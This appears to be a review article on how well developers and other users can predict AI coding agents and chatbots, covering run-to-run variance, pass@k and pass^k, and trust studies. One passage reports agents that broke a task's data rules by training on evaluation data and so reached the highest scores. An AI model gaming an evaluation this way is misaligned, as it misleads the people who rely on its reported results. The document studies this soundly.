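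Longer and more complicated tasks give a model's runs more chances to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on office software, reports that one model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense claim task and 0.10 on another. Scores varied most on tasks that involved several applications, where the agent had more decisions to make. How an agent works through a task can also vary when the developer repeats the same request. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each request ten times on the same codebase and found large differences in how much text the agent processed, and even larger differences in how many files it read.

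### What an average success rate hides

Suppose an erratic tool has a 90 percent chance of success on any attempt at any task, while a steady tool always solves 90 percent of tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a success rate of 90 percent, but if a developer repeats each task eight times, only the erratic tool's results will vary between attempts at the same task.

| Measure | Erratic tool | Steady tool |
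|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Chance that all eight attempts succeed | 43% | 90% |

Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k. The chance that all k succeed is pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", which *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced to measure reliability. Both are averages over tasks. If an agent succeeded in c of n recorded attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are

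pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a task with eight successes in ten attempts, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22 percent. The estimate of pass@5 is 100 percent, because any five of the ten attempts must include a success.

Pass@k suits developers who can recognise a good result and retry until one appears, while pass^k suits those who need the tool to work every time. The gap between the two is more useful for judging predictability than either score alone, because it gives the share of tasks on which k attempts produce a mixture of successes and failures. Neither score measures predictability directly, since a tool that always fails has a pass^k of zero and is very easy to predict.

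Devstral-2, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, succeeded on 63.5 percent of single attempts in the simpler harness. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 76.2 percent of tasks, and all five succeeded on 49.1 percent, so the results were mixed on about 27 percent. DeepSWE-preview, a weaker model, had mixed results on about 37 percent of tasks in the other harness.

These agents fall between the erratic tool and the steady one. Devstral-2's chance of success varied by task, and about two-thirds of its failures came from tasks on which all five attempts failed. If its chance had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded on all five attempts on only 10 percent of them. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a similar pattern for an older model, GPT-4o, in customer service. It succeeded on 61 percent of single attempts and passed all eight attempts on 25 percent of tasks,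 compared with the 2 percent expected if every task had equal odds. These agents therefore repeat many of their failures on the same tasks, and a developer could in principle learn which tasks those are.

### Which tasks will fail?

A developer learns from repeated failures only if they can recognise the tasks that cause them. Across 642 coding tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), differences between tasks explained 32 percent of the variation in success, while the choice of model explained 2.7 percent and the choice of harness 0.3 percent. The rest includes chance and each model's particular strengths. Some tasks were harder than others for all the models, but these figures don't show whether a developer can identify those tasks in advance.

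Developers can partly predict whether a model will solve a task by judging how hard the task is. SWE-bench Verified labels each task with an estimate of how long a developer would need. In Liu and Han's study, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved more than 80 percent of the tasks estimated to take under an hour and roughly half of the longer ones. Claude Opus 5.5 solved about 94 percent of the shorter tasks and just over 80 percent of the longer ones. So developers are right to be more careful with tasks that look hard, though they can't tell from the estimate which of those tasks the model will fail.

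A sensible expectation can also be right on average but wrong in most of the cases a developer remembers. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* compared how agents handled tidy and messy versions of the same code. Agents processed less text with the tidy version on 16 of 27 tasks and more on the other 11, with differences ranging from 47 percent less to 44 percent more. Two tasks in the same codebase could give opposite results, so someone who tried only three or four might easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

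### Measuring consistency apart from accuracy

The Princeton study of agent reliability by Rabanser and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to separate these properties. It covers models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers repeated the tasks with paraphrased instructions, with simulated technical failures, and with data in a different format. They also asked each agent afterwards how confident it was that it had succeeded. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

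| Measure | What it captures | Range across 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | | |
| Outcome | Repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Types of action | Repeated runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Order of actions | Repeated runs take actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Resources | Repeated runs cost about the same | 0.68–0.81 |
| **Robustness** | | |
| Faults | Accuracy survives technical failures | 0.81–1.00 |
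| Environment | Accuracy survives changes of format | 0.82–1.00 |
| Wording | Accuracy survives paraphrasing | 0.76–0.96 |
| **Predictability** | | |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | Confidence is higher for successes than for failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier score | Confidence is close to the actual result, task by task | 0.43–0.84 |
| **Safety** | | |
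| Compliance | The agent keeps to the rules | 0.67–0.99 |
| Harm | Violations are minor when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

With only five runs per task, an agent that passed or failed each run by coin toss would still have an average outcome score of about 0.2. Consistent failure also counts as consistency, so the least accurate agent, which succeeded on only 16.7 percent of tasks, scored 0.80, higher than most of the others. An earlier draft reported lower scores, from 0.30 to 0.75, because an error in the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results.

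Agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them, so a developer might correctly expect a mixture of searches, edits and tests without knowing which will come first. Paraphrasing a request disrupted agents more than technical failures did, especially on GAIA's open-ended questions, where a slightly different reading of the request could lead an agent to a different search. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task to choose from.

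The discrimination scores measure how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, with 0.5 being no better than chance. The most accurate agent, which succeeded 80 percent of the time, scored 0.54, so its confidence gives users little warning of failure. The length of a run may be a better warning sign. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one, so developers have some reason to check on an agent whose run is unusually long.

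The researchers used temperature zero where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. In *New Paper*, a blog post on the draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. They therefore doubt the straight-line projection that would take agents to perfect reliability within three years, though they acknowledge they could be wrong.

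Some newer models may already be steadier. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran coding agents three times on a set of 32 web applications. The standard deviation of the average grade across runs was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. But three runs are very few, and the average can stay stable even if different tasks succeed in each run.

### How many uses does it take?

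Even a tool with a fixed failure rate takes time to learn. Suppose it fails on a certain kind of task with probability f. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below f, a user needs enough clean results to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

For a failure rate f of 10 percent, n is 29, and for 1 percent it is 299. The approximation 3/f gives 30 and 300. A single failure raises the required n to 46 and 473.

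These numbers apply to each kind of task separately. A developer who hands over two database changes a week would need about 15 weeks of clean results to rule out a failure rate of 10 percent, and almost three years to rule out 1 percent. They would learn little from those changes about how the tool handles other work, such as time zones. The same arithmetic applies to an agent's habits. If an agent has asked permission before each of 30 deletions, the developer can be fairly confident that it skips the question less than one time in ten, which is weak support for switching on auto-approve.

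Users discover frequent failures much sooner than rare ones. If a tool fails half the time on some kind of task, the chance of five good results in a row is only 3 percent. If it fails 1 percent of the time, a user has an even chance of seeing no failure in the first 69 uses. So as tools become more correct, their remaining weak spots take longer to find, although not knowing about them also does less harm on average.

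Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) show in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that a few uses can easily mislead a user about how an agent behaves. They had three agents, each with two different models, improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on data meant only for evaluation. In the worst combination this happened in five of the 52 runs, so someone who tried it ten times would have a 36 percent chance of never seeing a violation. The seven highest scores in the study all came from runs that broke the rules, so a user who ran an agent several times and kept the best score could easily have chosen one of these runs.

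Comparing tools by experience is just as unreliable. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared agents running the same model, on three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of possible comparisons. They estimate that a team would need 39 to 113 runs of each agent to detect the largest differences they saw. The study covers a single task and only models with freely available weights, so the exact numbers won't apply everywhere.

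The limits of 30 and 300 uses rest on three assumptions:

- **Uses are independent.** Ten similar changes to the same file are likely to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.
- **The failure rate is fixed.** It may change when the developer moves to another project, or when the provider updates the model.
- **The user notices every failure.** Someone who notices only half of them needs about 59 clean results, not 29, to rule out a failure rate of 10 percent.

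In practice all three are likely to fail to some extent, usually in ways that slow learning. But people don't learn only by counting. A developer who sees an agent confuse local time with server time can work out why, and then expect trouble in every task that involves both. One failure they understand may teach them more than dozens of successes. Users can also read the agent's explanations or ask colleagues what has gone wrong for them. This lets them learn faster than the arithmetic suggests, if they generalise correctly.

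## Can users predict what a model will do?

Several teams have compared people's predictions of what a model would do with what it did, using exam questions and chatbots. There seems to be no published study in which developers predict, task by task, whether a coding agent will succeed or what it will do.

The Brier score, one of the measures in Princeton's tracker, rises when a forecaster gets the overall level of success wrong and also when they can't tell which tasks will fail. If p is the probability of success that someone gives a task, and o is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, the score for that task is

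(p − o)²

and the forecaster's overall score is the average across tasks. Zero is perfect, and saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25. (The tracker turns the scale round so that higher is better.) Take tool B from the worked example, which gets 80 of 100 tasks right and makes all its errors within a group of 25. A developer who gives every task an 80 percent chance scores 0.16. One who gives the 25 tasks a 20 percent chance and the rest 100 percent scores 0.04.

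### Generalising from one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, examined how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will get others right. Online participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, 15 from each participant. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, on subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles.

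For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people saw no connection and didn't change their estimate, so the researchers used BERT, a small language model, to pick out pairs that were more likely to change it. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT identified the one that had 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. So people generalise in a fairly regular way. They also seem to react more to mistakes. BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

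People's generalisations about a model can follow a regular pattern and still be wrong. Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about which position a football player held after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical one. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second right. Developers make the same kind of inference when they watch an agent handle one database change and expect it to handle the next.

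Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can be worse to use if people overestimate what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. The second model is at least as good at everything. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may assume it can do all mathematics. If they then give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong. The user of the weaker model gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors.

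To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored eight of them, including GPT-4, on how well people's beliefs matched their performance. The score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model gets the question right and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the user's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will. Confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones both raise the score. The weight α is high when mistakes are costly. At α = 99, a user should hand over a question only if they are at least 99 percent sure of a right answer. The researchers then divided the total by the highest possible total, so that scores run from 0 to 1.

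At α = 1, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models, 0.569. At α = 99, where mistakes count for much more, it had the lowest, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the highest, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The beliefs in this part of the study were BERT's estimates of what people would think, not what people said they thought, and the gap between the best and worst models at α = 99 is only 0.013. The score also does not reflect how many mistakes a model makes, because at high α it depends almost entirely on the questions the model gets wrong. A score of about 0.38 means users would have given the model a little over a 60 percent chance of answering those questions correctly. By this measure, people were about equally unprepared for the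 errors of all eight models, although GPT-4 made fewer errors.

Those models are long out of date, but *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that leading models from early 2025 still made mistakes on simple tests, where people would expect almost none. The study removed faulty questions, which had caused most of the apparent errors on most of the tests, and almost every model still got something wrong on almost every test. The study didn't ask anyone to predict the errors, but a user who judges a task by how easy it looks would probably have failed to predict many of them.

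Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested a decision closer to the one a developer faces. They showed 20 exam questions to 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. For each question, participants said they would use GPT-3.5-turbo, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

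Eighteen of the 20 participants did better the second time. Their accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 60 to 92 percent on elementary mathematics and from 13 to 87 percent on questions about global facts. But it fell from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 percent on machine learning, apparently because participants applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Practice may explain some of the gains, since participants saw the same questions twice and no comparison group repeated them without the teaching.

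An earlier experiment with the same questions found that teaching made no difference to how many questions the person and the model got right together. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may know the model will fail and still be unable to answer the question themselves, so this measure can miss a real improvement in forecasting. The same caution applies to studies that judge developers by how much work they finish.

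### Predicting a chatbot's character

Users may want to predict more than whether a model's answer will be right. Two studies from the MIT Media Lab, neither of which involved programming, asked people to predict how a chatbot would behave, for example whether it would be empathetic, honest or sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user).

The earlier study, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. Participants wrote its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show various traits. The researchers compared these predictions with scores they calculated from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

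To build the score for empathy, they had the model respond to a set of situations under instructions to be compassionate, and again under instructions to be detached. They averaged the activations for each set of responses and subtracted one average from the other. The result, b, is a direction in the space of possible activations. If a is the model's activation at the end of the participant's system prompt, the score is

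s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

which measures how far a extends in the direction of b. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that different traits were comparable.

Participants had some idea of what their prompts would do. For all 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have chatbots that scored higher on it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. But for 11 of the 15, their predictions were too high or too low on average. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than their scores showed, and less sycophantic. The largest gap was for seriousness, which they greatly underestimated.

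Some of this apparent optimism may come from the scores. The researchers tested them on prompts written to express each trait at one of five levels. The level explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the scores for empathy and four other pairs of traits, but only 56 to 57 percent for encouragement and sycophancy and 34 percent for hallucination (making things up). Three of the four desirable traits that participants overestimated belong to these weaker pairs: encouragement, honesty (treated as the opposite of sycophancy) and factualness (treated as the opposite of hallucination). The researchers also acknowledge that converting participants' coarse ratings to the scale of the scores may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

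About half of the participants saw their chatbot's scores in a circular chart before they talked to it. They rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. They also ended with more trust in the chatbot than the other participants, at 5.60 against 5.13, although the change in trust over the session didn't differ reliably between the groups. They didn't feel better able to predict unintended behaviour, they didn't revise their prompts more often, and their final chatbots didn't differ from those of the other group. The study can't show whether the chart made predictions more accurate, because participants made their predictions before they saw it.

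The same three researchers tested that with a newer display in a larger study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). The 246 participants read a chatbot's system prompt, predicted six traits, talked to the chatbot for ten minutes and then rated how it had behaved. Everyone did this twice, once with a helpful assistant and once with a bold character willing to play any role. Nobody saw a display in the first session. In the second, one group again saw none, another saw a fixed chart of the scores implied by the system prompt, and a third saw a chart that updated after every message, with a graph of each trait's history.

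For each participant, the researchers calculated the root mean square error across the six traits:

RMSE = √[ (1/6) Σ (rating − score)² ]

Ratings and scores both run from −1 to 1. Someone who is off by 0.65 on every trait has an error of 0.65, or 6.5 points on the −10 to 10 scale participants used. The formula squares the differences, so a few big misses raise the error more than many small ones. For example, two misses of 1.0 and four perfect ratings give an error of 0.58.

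These were the average errors in the first session:

| Participants' rating | Score it is compared with | Assistant | Role-play character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | At the start | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| After the chat | At the start | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| After the chat | Average over the chat | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After the chat | At the end | 0.70 | 0.73 |

These are large errors. If all of a chatbot's scores were within 0.5 of the midpoint, a participant who marked the midpoint for every trait would have an error of at most 0.5. After ten minutes of conversation, participants' ratings were further from the scores than their predictions before the chat. The role-play character was harder to judge, and in simulations its scores shifted slightly more in response to a single message.

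In the second session, people who saw either display made smaller errors than those who saw none, by about a third of a standard deviation. The changing chart worked better than the fixed one when the researchers compared ratings with the average score over the chat, but not with the score at the start or end. Most of the benefit came with the role-play character. Over the whole study, people who never saw a display gave the least accurate ratings, yet they became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale. People who saw a display did not become more confident.

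It is less clear that these people were wrong about the chatbot. The researchers calculated each score just before the model wrote its reply, and they tested the scores mainly on artificial prompts, not against human judgements of the participants' conversations. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy. Its replies read as supportive, but its empathy score was negative throughout. If the replies were kind, the participant described the chatbot's behaviour correctly and disagreed only with the measurement. The display also showed the same scores that the researchers used to mark the ratings, so some of the improvement may come from reading the chart. Karny and colleagues reply that participants still had to combine many readings into one judgement.

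Another participant did well by ignoring the chart. The fixed chart showed a mildly empathetic assistant, but the participant found it uncaring and gave it −0.7 for empathy. The scores had dropped to around −0.5 after the conversation turned to personal finance. So some people can follow a change in behaviour from the text alone, even if most in this study did not. Developers who write standing instructions for a coding agent make a similar prediction, but much of what an agent does is easier to verify than empathy, because they can look up which files it changed and which commands it ran.

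### Predicting how long the work will take

The best-known comparison of developers' forecasts with results is about how long tasks take. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

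The developers forecast that AI would shorten their tasks by 24 percent, and after the study they estimated that it had shortened them by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39 percent, and machine learning researchers predicted 38 percent.

The developers knew roughly which tasks were long and which were short, but they were wrong about whether AI would help. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. Forecasts can correlate strongly with actual times and still be far too low or too high. For example, forecasts of 30, 60 and 90 minutes for tasks that take 45, 90 and 135 correlate perfectly with the actual times, but all three are too low.

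More experience with the tools didn't clearly reduce the slowdown. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before, and 44 percent had used Cursor, but the previous Cursor users were slowed down about as much as the others. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made no meaningful difference. The slowdown also didn't shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. Beyond 50 hours, tasks were sped up by about 25 percent, but those tasks all came from a single developer. A second developer later told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. Including that person's tasks brings the speed-up to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether long experience helps, and the analysis measured their speed rather than their ability to predict the tool.

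Forecasting your own speed differs from forecasting what a model will do. Suppose the developer at the online shop correctly predicts that the familiar agent will fix the double delivery charge, add a test and tidy some unrelated code. They may still expect to spend five minutes undoing the tidying and end up spending 25. A developer can also forecast the time correctly but not the agent's behaviour, if the agent does something unexpected that happens to take as long to fix as they had allowed. In the METR trial, time with AI also included writing prompts, waiting for output (4 percent of the time in a sample of screen recordings) and reviewing or cleaning up the results (9 percent). Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's code suggestions, but nobody asked them to predict which ones they would accept.

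Speed is also harder to learn about than behavior, because a developer does each task either with AI or without it and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. This may be why developers' estimates barely moved after weeks of experience. A developer who predicts that an agent will leave the tests alone can check as soon as the agent stops. The trial is therefore good evidence that developers can misjudge how useful a tool is to them, but weak evidence about whether they can learn how it behaves.

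The tools in the trial are also old. METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer ones in August 2025 and collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial now worked about 18 percent faster with AI, and the 47 new ones about 4 percent faster. Both estimates are uncertain. The first ranges from a 38 percent speed-up to a 9 percent slowdown, and the second from a 15 percent speed-up to a 9 percent slowdown.

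METR considers even these figures unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take them two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to report the time spent on a task. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

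Developers held back the missing tasks because they were confident that AI would do them well, so those tasks would have been the most interesting test of their predictions. The remaining data offer a small hint that such expectations have some basis. A blog post by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, divided the tasks by how much time developers had expected AI to save. AI shortened the work by 12 percent on tasks where they had expected to save an hour or more, compared with 5 percent on the others. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying several and gives no margin of error, so the difference could easily be chance.

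### Predicting a coding agent

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with an engineer who is about to hand a bug to a coding agent and wonders how likely it is to succeed. The researchers put that question to AI agents rather than engineers. Some agents that succeeded on 22 percent of tasks predicted success on 77 percent. An agent with that success rate that gave every task a 77 percent chance would have a Brier score, a measure of prediction error, of 0.47. That is nearly twice the 0.25 it would get by answering 50 percent every time.

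The estimates the agents made before starting work tended to separate successes from failures better than those they made when reviewing the finished result, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. This suggests that the task itself contains some clues to whether an agent will succeed. Asking the agents to look for bugs gave the most realistic estimates.

Statistical methods can use such clues. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit, 2026) estimates an agent's chance of success on a coding task that no agent has tried yet. Its method combines features of the task, such as its description, the state of the code and the tests, with separate ratings for the agent's model and its harness. Success is therefore partly predictable in principle. However, the method can also draw on the correct solution, which a developer doesn't have when deciding whether to hand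 over a task, and on results from many agents on many tasks, far more than one person using one tool sees.

Developers may also misread the results they do see. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what must be true when it runs. They correctly judged 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Poor explanations made their judgements less accurate and raised their confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5.

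The participants were judging existing output, not forecasting it, but similar errors would also make later forecasts less accurate. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right and a developer reviews them as accurately as these programmers did. The developer would reject about 31 results, 21 of them correct, and accept about ten of the 20 failures. A developer who used these verdicts to learn which tasks the agent gets right would get a badly distorted picture. Real projects usually provide better evidence, such as failing tests and user complaints, but some of it arrives late.

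Beginners have even less information on which to base a prediction. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people who had never used an AI agent mostly managed the simple tasks the researchers gave them, but many were unsure what the agents could do, how much detail to put in a request and what they should do while an agent worked.

These studies suggest that people are better at ranking cases than at predicting the average result. METR's developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and the chatbot designers had some sense of which prompts would produce more empathy, but both groups were too optimistic on average. They were ranking task length and personality, though, so the studies don't show that developers can rank tasks by how likely an agent is to fail.

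None of this evidence covers long experience with one tool. Vafa and colleagues' survey typically took 12 minutes, the chatbot studies about half an hour, and the study by Stringham and colleagues no more than an hour and a quarter. METR's first trial ran for months, but before each task the developers forecast only how long it would take. Someone who has used the same coding agent every day for half a year has had far more feedback than anyone who predicted a model's behaviour in these experiments. They may predict the agent much better, or they may only have become more confident, like the people who talked to a chatbot without a display. METR could have begun to find out by also asking its developers, before each task, how likely they were to accept the agent's first attempt.

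## How does trust change over the first hours, weeks and months?

Researchers who have followed programmers over time have mostly asked about their attitudes, without comparing their expectations with what the tools then did. Such studies can show roughly when users start to feel they know a tool, but not when they can predict what it will do. In one class of university students, most of that feeling came within an hour.

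### The first hour and the first ten days

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 students on an advanced software engineering course at the University of California, San Diego. About half had never used GitHub Copilot, and most of the others had used it mainly for small tasks. The students rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) three times: near the start of an 80-minute class about Copilot, at the end of the class, and after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot.

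The first two questionnaires were separated by 53 minutes of class. The instructor spent 10 minutes explaining how language models generate text and why their output varies, and 15 demonstrating Copilot's features. Students then had 13 minutes to try Copilot on a small task. For the remaining 15 minutes, they watched the instructor go through the solution and use Copilot on a project they had already completed. The instructor made sure to show some cases in which Copilot was wrong.

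The ten-day project was harder. Each student used Copilot to add a feature to IDLE, a simple code editor of about 23,500 lines that comes with Python. The feature, "Go to Definition", takes the user from a function call to the function's definition. It needed only about 30 new lines, but students first had to find and understand the code that controlled the right-click menu.

| Statement (shortened) | Before the class | After the class | After the project |
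|---|---|---|---|
| I trust Copilot's output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14* |
| I know what will happen next time, because I understand Copilot's behaviour | 2.59 | 3.58* | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when I'm not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| I prefer to use Copilot for my tasks | 2.38 | 2.89* | 2.99 |
| Overall, I trust Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

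An asterisk marks a statistically significant change since the previous questionnaire.

Students' feeling that they knew what Copilot would do rose by 0.99 points during the class and by another 0.25 during the project, but only the first rise was significant. Their trust in Copilot's output didn't change significantly in either period, which suggests that the two attitudes can change separately.

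Nobody tested whether the students could predict what Copilot would do. They can't have learned much about its failure rate in 13 minutes, since a user needs about 29 good results in a row to rule out a failure rate of 10 percent. Their new confidence probably came from the explanation and the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues credit the ten-minute lesson on language models, but they had no comparison group without it, so they can't separate its effect from the effects of the demonstrations or of answering the same questions twice. They also acknowledge that students may have taken the class as an endorsement of Copilot.

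The statement is hard to interpret because it combines a claim (I know what will happen) with a reason (I understand how the tool behaves). A student who had just learned that Copilot's output is partly random might agree more strongly because they now understood why it varied, even if they could predict it no better than before.

The researchers could have used the project to test students' predictions by asking everyone beforehand whether Copilot would find the file that needed changing, then comparing the answers with what happened and with how well each student felt they knew the tool. One student wrote that Copilot couldn't identify the file, even with access to the entire codebase, and that they had to find it themselves after asking "many times". Someone who had foreseen this failure would probably have looked for the file sooner. Among the 26 students who said they trusted Copilot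 less after the project, 31 percent mentioned its inability to find the right code.

Shah and colleagues also asked students whether their trust had changed. After the class, 49 percent said it had risen and 17 percent said it had fallen. After the project, 39 percent said it had risen since the project began, and 37 percent said it had fallen. Of the 35 students who trusted Copilot more after the class, 17 reported a further rise after the project and 14 reported a fall, so the early rise didn't reliably predict what they would think ten days later. Earlier experience didn't make trust noticeably steadier either. Among students who had used Copilot before the course, equal shares reported a rise and a fall after the project. But only about a quarter of them had used it on a large codebase, so this kind of work with Copilot was new to most of them.

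Almost three times as many students reported a rise in trust during the class as reported a fall, yet the average rating for trust in Copilot's output went down slightly. Students may have misremembered their earlier attitude, or taken "overall trust" to include how useful Copilot seemed. The most common reason they gave for trusting it more was that they had learned about its features, which makes a tool more useful without making its output more accurate. Anyone who measures time to trust with a single question risks mixing usefulness with accuracy.

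By the end of the project, students could say more specifically what Copilot could and couldn't do. More than a third of the 71 students said that it needed a competent programmer, meaning that they'd had to do part of the task by hand. Over half of those whose trust had fallen mentioned this, as did 29 percent of those whose trust had risen. The same limitation can evidently accompany either change in trust, perhaps because some students had expected less help to begin with. Five of the 17 students whose trust stayed the same said that Copilot had performed as they expected. These are the only answers that come close to describing a successful prediction, and the students gave them after seeing the results.

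### Where the 11 weeks come from

Few researchers have followed working developers for longer than this. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) mentions a six-week trial at a large bank, in which researchers surveyed participants repeatedly as they adopted an assistant. It also mentions a three-week randomised trial that compared developers' beliefs before and after they gained access to one. The researchers who ran that trial recommended that later studies last six months to a year, to see whether beliefs changed further.

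People often repeat a more exact figure, that users need 11 weeks to get used to an AI assistant. It comes from Microsoft, which asked 1,300 users of Microsoft 365 Copilot about their experiences. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office work, such as summarising documents and meetings, and is a different product from GitHub Copilot. The users had a variety of jobs, either at Microsoft itself or at companies that had adopted the product early, and all had used it for at least three weeks. Microsoft reports the share who noticed each of four benefits, by length of use:

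| Benefit users reported | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | More than 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| Enjoy work more | 45% | 49% | 57% |
| Able to attend fewer meetings | 18% | 22% | 37% |
| Better work-life balance | 23% | 27% | 34% |

Microsoft's own figures don't support its claim that 11 weeks is the "breakthrough moment" when most people say that Copilot has improved their productivity, enjoyment of work, work-life balance and number of meetings. Even among those who had used Copilot for longest, only about a third reported fewer meetings or a better work-life balance. Two-thirds already felt more productive at six weeks. Enjoyment of work was the only measure to pass 50 percent after week 10, and it rose only from 49 to 57 percent.

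The number 11 seems to come from Microsoft's last group of users, which includes everyone with more than 10 weeks of use. Some people in that group may have used Copilot for much longer, so the figures can't show that anything in particular happens in week 11. If Microsoft compared different people at each stage, some of the increase could come from disappointed users giving up. Suppose 100 people start using an assistant and 60 find it helpful. If 20 of the other 40 stop using it, the share of remaining users who find it helpful rises from 60 to 75 percent, although nobody has changed their mind.

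Microsoft wanted to know how long people take to form a habit of using AI. Its figures describe the benefits that office workers noticed, not how far they trusted Copilot or how well they could predict it. Eleven weeks may be a reasonable length for a company's trial, but the figures can't be used to estimate how long a developer needs to learn what a coding agent will do.

### Six months of professional use

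Vella and Blincoe's own study covers a longer period. They sent questionnaires to professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 engineers who used AI coding assistants completed both. All 95 were already using the assistants when they completed the first questionnaire, so these were not necessarily their first six months of use.

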